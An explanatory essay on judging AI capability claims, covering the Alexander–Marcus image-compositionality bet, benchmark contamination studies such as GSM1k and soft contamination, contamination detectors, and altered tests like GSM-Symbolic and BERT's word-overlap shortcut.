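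Alexander himself scored a set of pictures that Google's Imagen 3 made in December 2024 at three out of five. That would have been enough to win, but he could not reach Chen for confirmation, so he let the bet run. On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's image generator at the time, and it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers still thought the ball was orange, but Alexander needed only three correct scenes to win.

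| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | no | no | no (0 of 10 images) | no | yes |
| Cat in top hat | no | yes | yes (9 of 10) | yes | yes |
| Llama with bell | no | no (raters split) | no (0 of 10) | yes | yes |
| Fox in lipstick | no | no | no (0 of 10) | no | yes |
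| Farmer with ball | no | no | yes (2 of 10) | yes | yes |
| Marked by | Alexander | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Alexander and Branwen |

### How demanding the terms were

Suppose a model gets each image right with probability *p*, whatever the scene. By the formula for picking the best of several attempts, it passes a given prompt with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. It wins if it passes three, four or five of the prompts, so

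P(win) = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

| Images correct (*p*) | Chance of passing one prompt (*q*) | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that got only one picture in ten right would probably have won the bet, and one that got about one in fifteen right would have had an even chance. When Alexander first claimed victory, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks cannot handle compositionality, objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022) that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. He also objected that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best. If four models each had a 32% chance of winning, at least one of them would win 79% of the time. The terms let Alexander choose the model but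 did not say whether he had to choose before seeing the pictures.

Ten tries are especially generous when a detail has only two likely outcomes. A model that put the lipstick on the fox or the astronaut at random would have a 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, chance of putting it on the fox at least once in ten images. One of Surge AI's raters noticed that DALL-E 2 sometimes put it on the fox and sometimes on the astronaut. DALL-E 2 still failed because the rest of the scene had to be right in the same picture.

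In one respect, though, the terms were stricter than the table suggests. The calculation treats all five scenes as equally hard, and they were not. Eleven of DALL-E 3's fifty images were correct, or 22%. A model with a 22% success rate on every scene would win the bet more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 lost because the bet required correct images of three different scenes, and nine of its eleven were of the same cat scene.

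GPT-4o did far better than the terms required. A model that got one image in ten right would draw all five scenes on the first try only once in 100,000 attempts. Even a model that got 55% of images right would do it 5% of the time, so GPT-4o's success rate on these prompts was probably above one half, though five images are too few to estimate it more precisely.

### Was it mastery?

Alexander began his 2025 post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed AI had mastered image compositionality.

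One of his reasons was possible contamination. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and AI companies employ many subcontractors who could prepare pictures for a known prompt. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that it was trivial to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty. One commenter had suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, which has the same structure as the astronaut and fox prompt, and found the resulting picture convincing. Marcus's own post also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

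A model that had only learned the five published scenes should have failed on these new prompts. The published prompts had been online for nineteen months when DALL-E 3 failed three of them, so publicity had not helped it much. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation of GPT-4o's result, but the new examples do not give a success rate, because neither man reported how many prompts he had tried.

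Marcus had a stronger argument when he said that success on a few prompts is not mastery. He asked GPT-4o to draw a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, all lined up on a stage. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus said he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

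Alexander answered that he had already reported a similar failure at the end of his post. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key, and the model could not quite do it. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that he could not prove this was the cause.

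Some of the difficulty comes from the marking, because if one wrong detail fails a picture, any imperfect system will struggle with long prompts. Suppose a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will draw a scene with three details correctly 73% of the time, but a scene with ten only 35% of the time. The chance that it fails the longer one four times in a row is 18%. Marcus's four failures are therefore compatible with a model that gets most details right. They do refute the claim that GPT-4o can draw whatever anyone describes, which the word "master" suggests.

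The mistakes followed a pattern, however. The models put back the missing arm and a missing wheel, just as red basketballs had kept turning orange. This suggests that the models had particular trouble with unusual details, on top of any trouble with long lists.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, tested that weakness in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He used seventeen prompts from 2022, including a rabbit with human ears and a violin with no bridge. He gave ChatGPT three tries at each, explaining what was wrong after each failure. It failed eleven of the seventeen in November 2024 but only four in July 2025, when it also failed a new prompt about bicycle pedals. These results are better evidence than either side's handpicked examples because Davis kept the prompts fixed and reported the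 successes along with the failures.

Davis also marked strictly. When he asked for "a coffee cup with many holes", GPT-4o drew one full of coffee, and he failed it because the coffee would run out, although the prompt didn't require the cup to hold coffee. In the drawing of a bicycle without wheels, the last remaining fault was the chain. His marking is reasonable for testing whether the model understood how objects work, which was his aim. Someone testing only whether it could follow the description would probably have counted fewer failures.

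### The models of 2026

The test that Marcus made famous, drawing a horse riding an astronaut, now looks easy. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus criticised the image models of 2022. DALL-E 2 in particular had trouble telling a horse riding an astronaut from an astronaut riding a horse. In April 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who asks new models for a pelican riding a bicycle, shared a picture drawn by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The picture is enough to refute the claim that image models cannot draw a horse riding an astronaut, though one picture that somebody chose to post doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

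The same model has had more trouble removing and counting parts, which Marcus's stage prompt also required. Keleher asks every new model for a spider without its left front leg. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* reports that Images 2.0 came closer than any earlier model but removed the wrong leg. When he tried to correct this, he got a spider with five legs.

Image models also make mistakes with labels. Marcus's *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"* describes a bicycle diagram from a newer ChatGPT model in which the big gear at the back was labelled as the rear brake. The linguistics blog Language Log was still collecting examples of bad labels in August 2026, in *AI image (mis)labelling*. But labelling requires knowing what each part is, so a model could fail at it and still be good at arranging a scene.

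In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that larger models will not fix the remaining failures. They blame training data that rarely includes descriptions of what is absent from a picture, and a network design that they consider unsuited to strict logic. The first cause would explain why the wheels keep appearing. But ChatGPT, which got Davis's violin with no bridge wrong three times in November 2024, drew it correctly at the first attempt the following July. That is only one prompt, but it shows that a model can sometimes leave out a part when told to.

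Marcus predicted in 2025 that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He may well be right, but the prediction is less risky than it sounds. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in a thousand had an obvious mistake, there would be 4 million failures a week. To test the prediction, somebody would have to specify how many prompts a searcher may try and how many the model must fail.

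### What the agreement settled

Because the terms were on record, Vitor could not ask for nine good images out of ten once GPT-4o had succeeded, and Alexander could not count Parti's eleventh image. The date also mattered, as Vitor later remarked that he would have won a two-year bet.

The written criteria still needed a judge. Alexander and Surge's raters applied the same criteria to the same Imagen pictures, but he passed three scenes and they passed one. He had money and pride at stake, and "in every particular" left him room to be lenient. The outcome was also hard to predict. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 90% chance that some model would satisfy Chen in 2023 (Metaculus, *ai image model bet in 2023*, 2022), but none did. They had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

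Vitor conceded in 2025, but he was unhappy that Alexander had changed the humans to robots, announced his victory and then retracted it, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour towards someone he had a real bet with, and apologised. The change to robots did not affect the final result, because GPT-4o drew humans, but it could have affected the result in 2022, because the robots made the farmer harder to judge.

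The agreement could not settle whether the five scenes were a good test of Vitor's claims. He had said that drawing such scenes takes a world model, and that systems like DALL-E do not have one. GPT-4o's success casts doubt on that pair of claims, but he could reply that a model can draw these scenes without a world model, that GPT-4o has one, or that GPT-4o is not a system like DALL-E. Looking back, Vitor thought that the prompts had been a bit too easy and that a true solution was still far away.

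The bet did not cleanly test Alexander's explanation of progress either. In 2022 he guessed that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all these problems. DALL-E 3 solved two of the five. GPT-4o solved the rest, but it makes images with the same network that handles text, whereas DALL-E 2 and 3 were separate image generators. The terms allowed any kind of model, so Alexander won fairly, but his win is weak evidence that size alone was enough.

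### Correcting a test and moving the goalposts

Alexander had taken the bet because he thought he had seen the argument before. A critic lists things that a model gets wrong and says they require real intelligence, then finds new ones when a bigger model gets them right. People call this moving the goalposts. Alexander had given a later version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong, and by his count it got between five and seven right.

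Marcus's defence, which Alexander quotes in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, is that the models do improve on any given example but the underlying problem remains. The psychologist Steven Pinker took his side, arguing in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more...* that it makes no sense to settle on one benchmark for good, because scientists need sharper tests as they learn more about a phenomenon.

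Pinker is right that critics may change a test, but they need to name a fault in it that other people can look for, and the machine's passing is not such a fault. Contamination is one, and when people looked for it by trying new prompts, GPT-4o mostly did well. Having only five prompts is another, and Marcus had complained about it in 2022, before anyone knew who would win. A critic who says that drawing the fox cannot have required understanding, since a machine has now done it, has found no fault in the test and has only decided that whatever a machine can do doesn't count.

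A critic who corrects a test should also admit what the old test refuted and say what result on the new one would change his mind. Marcus did the first when he conceded the bet. He only partly did the second when he offered another bet, because his offer included a date but no prompts or judge.

Enthusiasts also change the test after seeing the result, usually by making it easier. Alexander did this in September 2022 when, after seeing the picture, he excused a robot for not looking like a farmer. Calling a bet on three scenes out of five a bet on mastery has a similar effect, because it enlarges the claim after the machine has passed the easier test.

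One of Alexander's readers suggested improving the test by having Branwen or somebody else write extra prompts of similar difficulty. The two sides could have agreed on a template in 2022, such as a style, a person, a place and an animal with something odd about it, and let the judge fill it in on the day of the test, so that nobody could have trained a model on the exact prompts. Fifty prompts with one image each would have needed the same number of images as five prompts with ten each, and would have given both sides a success rate.

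## Benchmark scores and answers already seen in training

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, often hundreds or thousands, with a rule for marking the answers. It can measure a success rate, which five prompts could not. But researchers publish most benchmarks so that everyone can use the same one, and developers train language models on text from the web. A model's training data may therefore include the questions and their answers. This possibility mattered little for the drawing bet but has mattered a great deal for some benchmark scores.

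### Three ways a question can leak

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with a school math problem. Jack has a 12-inch stack of 6 books, and 80 pages make an inch. How many pages does each book have on average? The answer is 160.

The training data may contain an exact copy of this problem. If it does, the model can print 160 without multiplying or dividing, so its right answer is not evidence that it can do arithmetic.

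The training data may instead contain a paraphrase, in which Maria owns a pile of 6 tomes with the same thickness and the same 80 pages to the inch. A model needs some skill with language to recognise that this is the same problem as Jack's, but it can still answer without doing the arithmetic.

The training data may instead contain a problem of the same form with different numbers, such as Emily's stack of 5 notebooks, 15 inches high at 90 pages an inch. Her answer, 270, doesn't answer Jack's problem, so a model that learned from hers still has to apply the method to his numbers. If it gets the right answer, that is good evidence that it can solve problems of this form, but poor evidence that it could find a method for a form it had never practised.

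Leaks of benchmark material into training data are often accidental. Public code repositories store benchmark problems next to their solutions, people discuss the questions in forums, and developers train models on text written by other models, and some of that text closely resembles a benchmark. A developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank can also train on benchmark material deliberately.

It is possible to work out how much harm exact copies could do. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions, and gets a share *a* of the others right by its own efforts. Its score is

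*S* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, so *a* = (*S* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

If a model scores 80% on a test and memorised a fifth of the answers, its success rate on the remaining questions is 75%. If it memorised half, the rate is 60%. Someone who believes the model can solve only 20% of such problems without memorisation has to suppose that it memorised three quarters of the test. How far "it was in the training data" explains a score therefore depends on how much of the test was memorised, and people who make this claim seldom say how much.

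### A fresh copy of an old test

The most direct way to find *a* is to write new questions. In 2024 the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that nearly every developer reported scores on. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k.

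A fresh test is only informative if it is as hard as the old one, so most of the work went into matching the difficulty. Paid writers, working without language models, saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped some more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

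The new problems were a good match for the old ones from GSM8K. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models whose training data could have included GSM8K did worse on the new problems. The table shows the range of drops within each model family, where a negative drop means the model did better on the new test.

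| Family (number of models) | Drop, in percentage points | Best model on the new test | Its old and new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi (2) | 3.5 to 8.0 | Yi-34B-Chat | 68.5%, 65.0% |
| Phi (6) | 1.1 to 6.3 | Phi-3-medium-4k | 87.4%, 85.4% |
| Llama 3 (4) | 1.1 to 6.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4%, 90.0% |
| Mistral (10) | −0.1 to 3.5 | Mistral Large | 85.3%, 85.4% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (4) | −1.2 to 0.9 | GPT-4o | 93.1%, 92.9% |
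| Claude (4) | −2.2 to 0.9 | Claude 2.1 | 88.7%, 89.1% |
| Gemini (4) | −3.8 to 0.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7%, 89.2% |

A drop in a single model's score is weak evidence. On tests of this size, a difference of two or three points can easily be chance, and the prompt also affects the result. A mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 3.1 points higher on the new test with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with another. It scored around 20% with the standard prompt and at least 70% with the other, so the first comparison probably measured little besides the model's trouble with the answer format. Drops across a family of models are better evidence, and nine of the ten Mistral models and all six Phi models scored lower on the new test.

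These results refute the strong version of the memorization objection, that models merely repeat school problems they have seen. Even Phi-2, one of the worst-affected models, solved half of the new problems, though its score was about six points lower than on the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that the drops are small in the strongest models because a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not the answers have leaked. The developers of those models may instead have filtered their data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues find this less likely because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone.

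The formula above supports them. The expected drop is *S* − *a*, which equals *c*(1 − *a*), so it shrinks as ability grows. Yi-6B-Chat solved 35.7% of the new problems, and its 8-point drop is what one would expect if it had memorised 12% of the old ones. If GPT-4o had memorised the same 12%, its drop would have been less than one point, too small to distinguish from chance. The near-zero drops therefore don't prove that the training data was clean, but they do establish that the scores didn't depend on leaked answers, which is enough to use those scores against the claim that "machines cannot solve school arithmetic problems".

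Memorised questions were only part of the cause of the drops. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest (0.36). The Llemma models dropped very little even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, and one of the models with the largest drops did not give the text of GSM8K an especially high probability. A developer can overfit a test even if its questions never enter the training data, for instance by training many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

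### Rewarding a model at random

In 2025 several groups trained Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and the training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Normally the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The groups reported that Qwen2.5's scores on standard mathematics tests went up even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

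A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so whatever raised the score must have been in the model already. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings its skill out, or it might have memorised the tests.

The first check for memory was to cut questions short. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, up to "*n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Nobody could work out the rest of the question from those opening words.

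Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the mathematical version of Qwen reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the questions correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after Qwen, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

Wu and colleagues then built a test that could not have leaked into Qwen's earlier training data. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines random numbers and operations into calculations of 1 to 20 steps, and they trained Qwen on 5-step and 10-step calculations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up better than the best of its sixteen attempts before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

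They also suggest how random rewards could raise scores on a memorised test. The training method discourages large changes. With random rewards, its net effect is to push a token's probability back whenever it moves by more than 20% of its previous value. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes from either side cancel out. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. The training therefore strengthens tokens that the model already gave a high probability, and on a memorised test these often make up the right answer.

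This mechanism would strengthen any confident habit, though, including a good one. Rulin Shao and colleagues, who reported the effect, had suggested that random rewards bring out Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. RandomCalculation doesn't fully rule this out, because its long sums differ from competition problems and Wu and colleagues had to use a different reward for them, with partial credit for near misses. New competition problems would have made a cleaner comparison. Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from Qwen getting used to the prompt format, since the untrained model scored much better without it.

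The results on truncated questions are harder to dismiss, and they are enough to rule out MATH-500 as evidence about this model. But they don't show that Qwen was bad at mathematics. When trained with correct rewards, it did better than Llama on the random sums, and it did well on some recent competition problems that it could not complete from memory.

### Soft contamination

Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data, usually by deleting any text that shares a long enough run of words with a question. This filter can miss questions that have been reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much gets through. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, however different the wording.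 They call training on such examples soft contamination.

They searched 1% of the general text and all of the later, more specialised data used to train Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose developers publish all of its training data. A program turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question. A language model then judged which of these were real duplicates.

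Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. When the team ran the duplicates they had found through the filters that developers describe in their own reports, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The search also turned up an old-fashioned leak. About half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores, was in the training data word for word. (The Olmo team has since corrected this.)

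Spiesberger and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds, because the judge missed many true duplicates and most of the general text went unsearched. But false matches also inflate the CodeForces figure. In a sample the team labelled by hand, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. At that rate, a problem with a hundred unrelated candidates would have a 99.6% chance of at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the matches, so the true error rate must be lower, but a count of problems with at least one match is very sensitive to it. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest candidates were duplicates.

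The team trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves to see how duplicates affect the score. MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles told as stories.

| Benchmark | Score before | After exact copies (copied half, other half) | After semantic duplicates (duplicated half, other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88%, 87% | 86–88%, 86–88% |
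| MBPP | 46% | 63%, 49% | 55%, 54% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48%, 43% | 28–39%, 28–37% |

On MuSR the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form, so it cannot have been recalling their answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain reaches new questions from the same benchmark but not other benchmarks of the same ability. Their evidence that the gain doesn't reach other benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 found the comparison test for MuSR so hard that it scored close to chance both before and after training. After training on MBPP duplicates, the model did improve on a related benchmark, from 55% to 67%. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten puzzles didn't raise the score, and one kind of rewrite lowered it.

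The training examples also included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and imitating that reasoning may explain part of the gain on MuSR.

A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The team estimated that each MBPP question has about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples, and gave MuSR questions the same number, mixed in with ordinary data. Three models each scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the duplicates, on the half of MuSR whose questions had not been duplicated. That is a large effect, but the models' exposure to the benchmark was high in one respect. Duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each, made up 5% of the training data, and the models went through that data ten times. MuSR itself had no natural duplicates in the data that the team searched.

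Whether soft contamination undermines a score depends on the claim being tested. A model that learned to write short Python functions from thousands of similar exercises still refutes the claim that machines cannot write one on request, just as a student who passes after doing all the past papers has learned to answer such papers. But the same score has no bearing on the claim that machines cannot handle problems unlike those they have practised.

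Soft contamination also limits what GSM1k results can show. People could hardly tell its problems from those in GSM8K, so a model that had practised thousands of problems in the GSM8K style would have had the same advantage on both tests. The drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k therefore reflects knowledge of particular questions and almost none of the benefit of practising that type of problem.

### Why detectors fail

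Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so most detectors look for signs in the model's behaviour. The most common sign is confidence, because a model tends to give higher probability to text it has seen. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks its own test sets with a variation on this idea called CoDeC, which measures the probability a model gives a question with and without extra examples as context, and counts how often the examples lower that probability. Extra examples usually help a model predict unfamiliar text, but are more likely to disrupt its predictions of text it has memorized.

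Methods for detecting leaked benchmark questions work worse on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers usually make these models in two stages, first training on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately leaked half the questions from six benchmarks into the first stage. They then measured how often each of ten detectors ranked a leaked question above one that had not leaked, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

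After the first stage of training, the best detector was right 89% of the time, and a simpler one, based on the model's confidence in its own answers, was right 75% of the time. A short second stage on clean problems cut these figures to 80% and 61%, and a longer second stage reduced the simpler detectors almost to chance. The contaminated model still scored higher, averaging 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model that had the same second stage but had never seen the questions.

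When benchmark questions leaked at the very end of training, into models that could already reason well, nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. One of these models had gained 12 points. Wang and colleagues found that it had become more confident about leaked and unleaked questions by about the same amount. A detector that relies on a difference between the two therefore can't identify the leaked questions, even when the score has risen a good deal. So when a detector finds no leak, that is weak evidence that the training data was clean.

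Lan and colleagues try to detect remembered answers by making the model give its final answer at once, without reasoning. They compare its scores on the original questions with its scores on versions that have new wording and new numbers. A model that has no chance to work anything out should do equally badly on both, unless it remembers the original answers.

They tried this on a version of Qwen2.5 whose developers said they had trained it on the practice questions from MATH, the source of MATH-500. Without reasoning, it got 49% of the original questions right, 43% of paraphrases and 31% of the versions with new numbers. On GSM1k, which was too recent for this model to have seen, changing the numbers made almost no difference (23% and 22%), which suggests that the drop on MATH-500 didn't happen simply because published problems have more convenient numbers.

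The method also flagged GPT-4o, but not the later GPT-5.1. Without reasoning, GPT-4o got 38% of MATH-500 right and 33% of the altered versions. Outsiders can reach models like these only through a company's service, so the testers can only ask for an immediate answer and check that no reasoning comes back.

The "contamination confidence" that Lan and colleagues report is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming that contamination was as likely as not beforehand. They calculate it from *p*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing had leaked. For small *p*, the evidence can favour contamination by odds of at most 1/(−*e p* ln *p*) to 1, which they convert into a probability. If *p* is 0.05, these maximum odds are about 2.5 to 1 and the confidence is 71%. The 86% they report for GPT-4o on GSM8K means that the probability of contamination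 is at most 86% under that assumption.

Even a perfect contamination detector would show only that the answers leaked, not whether the model could have solved the problems without them. Even if GPT-4o had seen GSM8K in training, it also solved 92.9% of the new problems in GSM1k, almost exactly its score on GSM8K. When Lan and colleagues let the contaminated Qwen model reason, it correctly answered 95.8% of the GSM8K questions it had trained on and 96.2% of the versions with new numbers, so it didn't need the answers it remembered.

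### Who has to show what

Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that whoever draws an inference from a score must support the assumptions behind it, so the burden falls first on the person who cites the benchmark. One assumption is that the questions were new to the model. A sceptic may reasonably trust the score less, even without evidence of cheating, if the questions were public before the model was trained, the answers are short and fixed, and the developer, who is the one able to search the training data, discloses nothing about it.

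How much to discount a score for possible training on the answers depends on the model and the test. None of the roughly sixty models tested on GSM1k scored more than about 8 points lower on it than on GSM8k, so a discount of about that size is fair for a middling model on a popular test, even without evidence that it had seen the answers. A discount of 50 points needs evidence, such as Qwen's ability to complete test questions when given only part of them. Suspicion should count for more when a model does far better on one public test than on others that measure the same ability.

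A score needs no discount for leaked answers if people wrote the questions after the model's training ended, because the model cannot have memorised them. A sceptic who replies that the training data must have included similar questions is making a different objection, that the model had practised on problems of that kind. This may be right, but it matters only if the original claim was about unpractised problems. As with any rival explanation, the sceptic should also name a problem that the model would fail if the explanation were correct.

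Testing a model on new questions is better than trying to detect leaks because it directly measures how well the model answers questions it hasn't seen. It also works without access to the training data, regardless of how a leak happened or how well it was hidden. A program can write some of the questions, as in RandomCalculation and in GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into school math problems. People can also write questions and keep them secret until the test, as First Proof did with research problems whose solutions its mathematicians had not published.

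Scale AI paid about $180,000 for GSM1k, a newly written test, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set. Such questions don't stay private for long, because testing a company's model means sending the questions to the company. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that companies would train on them, but held back a few unused problems in case they did. If new problems match an old test too closely, models trained on the old test still have an advantage. Finding out how far an ability extends therefore requires problems that differ from the old ones in more than their numbers.

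## Altered tests: shortcuts and memorized patterns

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, was exhibiting a horse called Clever Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery, and Hans often answered correctly even when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, for example by having them hold up a number card without looking at it. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten when the questioner did not.

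Pfungst found that questioners who knew the answer leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans used these movements as cues to start and stop tapping, and the questioners did not know they were making them.

Using questioners who did not know the answer was a very good control, because a sum is equally hard whether or not the questioner knows the answer. Pfungst also tried blinkers, and Hans did badly when he could not see the questioner. That result alone would have been weaker evidence, because blinkers might bother even a horse that could add.

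### Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for a similar shortcut in BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. BERT had to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, and it got 84% right on a standard test. McCoy and colleagues suspected it was relying on word overlap, because in its training examples a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually did follow.

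"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested BERT on pairs of sentences in which the second contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT classified the second sentence as following from the first in most of these pairs, and scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was nearly always right when word overlap pointed to the correct answer.

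BERT is an old model, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 85% of a test's questions. A model that uses only the shortcut will score 85%, and so will a model that has the ability but makes mistakes 15% of the time. Adding more questions of the same kind won't distinguish the two. But on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the first model will score 0% and the second will still score about 85%. Using such questions is one way to apply Harding and Sharadin's requirement that an output change when the question changes in a way that matters.

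BERT's below-chance score is better evidence that it relied on word overlap than an ordinary drop would have been. If the new sentences had merely confused BERT, it should have scored near chance. It scored lower because it made the specific mistakes expected from a model that relies on word overlap. A drop with no pattern in the mistakes could also mean that the new questions were harder.

McCoy and colleagues then added pairs of this kind to the training data, and BERT learned to get most of them right. The original failure was therefore good evidence about BERT as trained by Google and on the standard examples, but poor evidence that networks of its type could not learn the task.

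### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known altered test of a language model's reasoning. It turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates in which the names and numbers are variables. Each template sets a range for every number and conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems. These kept the wording and steps of the original problems, unlike the problems in GSM1k, which were newly written.

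The team tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and asking it to think step by step. They reasoned that a student who really understands a problem can solve it whatever the numbers are. They also made harder versions by adding clauses. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. Two added clauses lower the price again after 25 minutes and take 25% off a bill over $10.

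The last and most famous version adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives scores for six of the models. The last column is one minus the ratio of the irrelevant-clause score to the score with new names and numbers. It estimates the share of otherwise solvable problems that each model got wrong because of the clause.

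| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause | Share lost to the irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% | 78% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% | 75% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% | 34% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% | 30% |
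| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 17% |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the originals, though GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. This is a "machines cannot do X" claim limited to language models as they stood in 2024.

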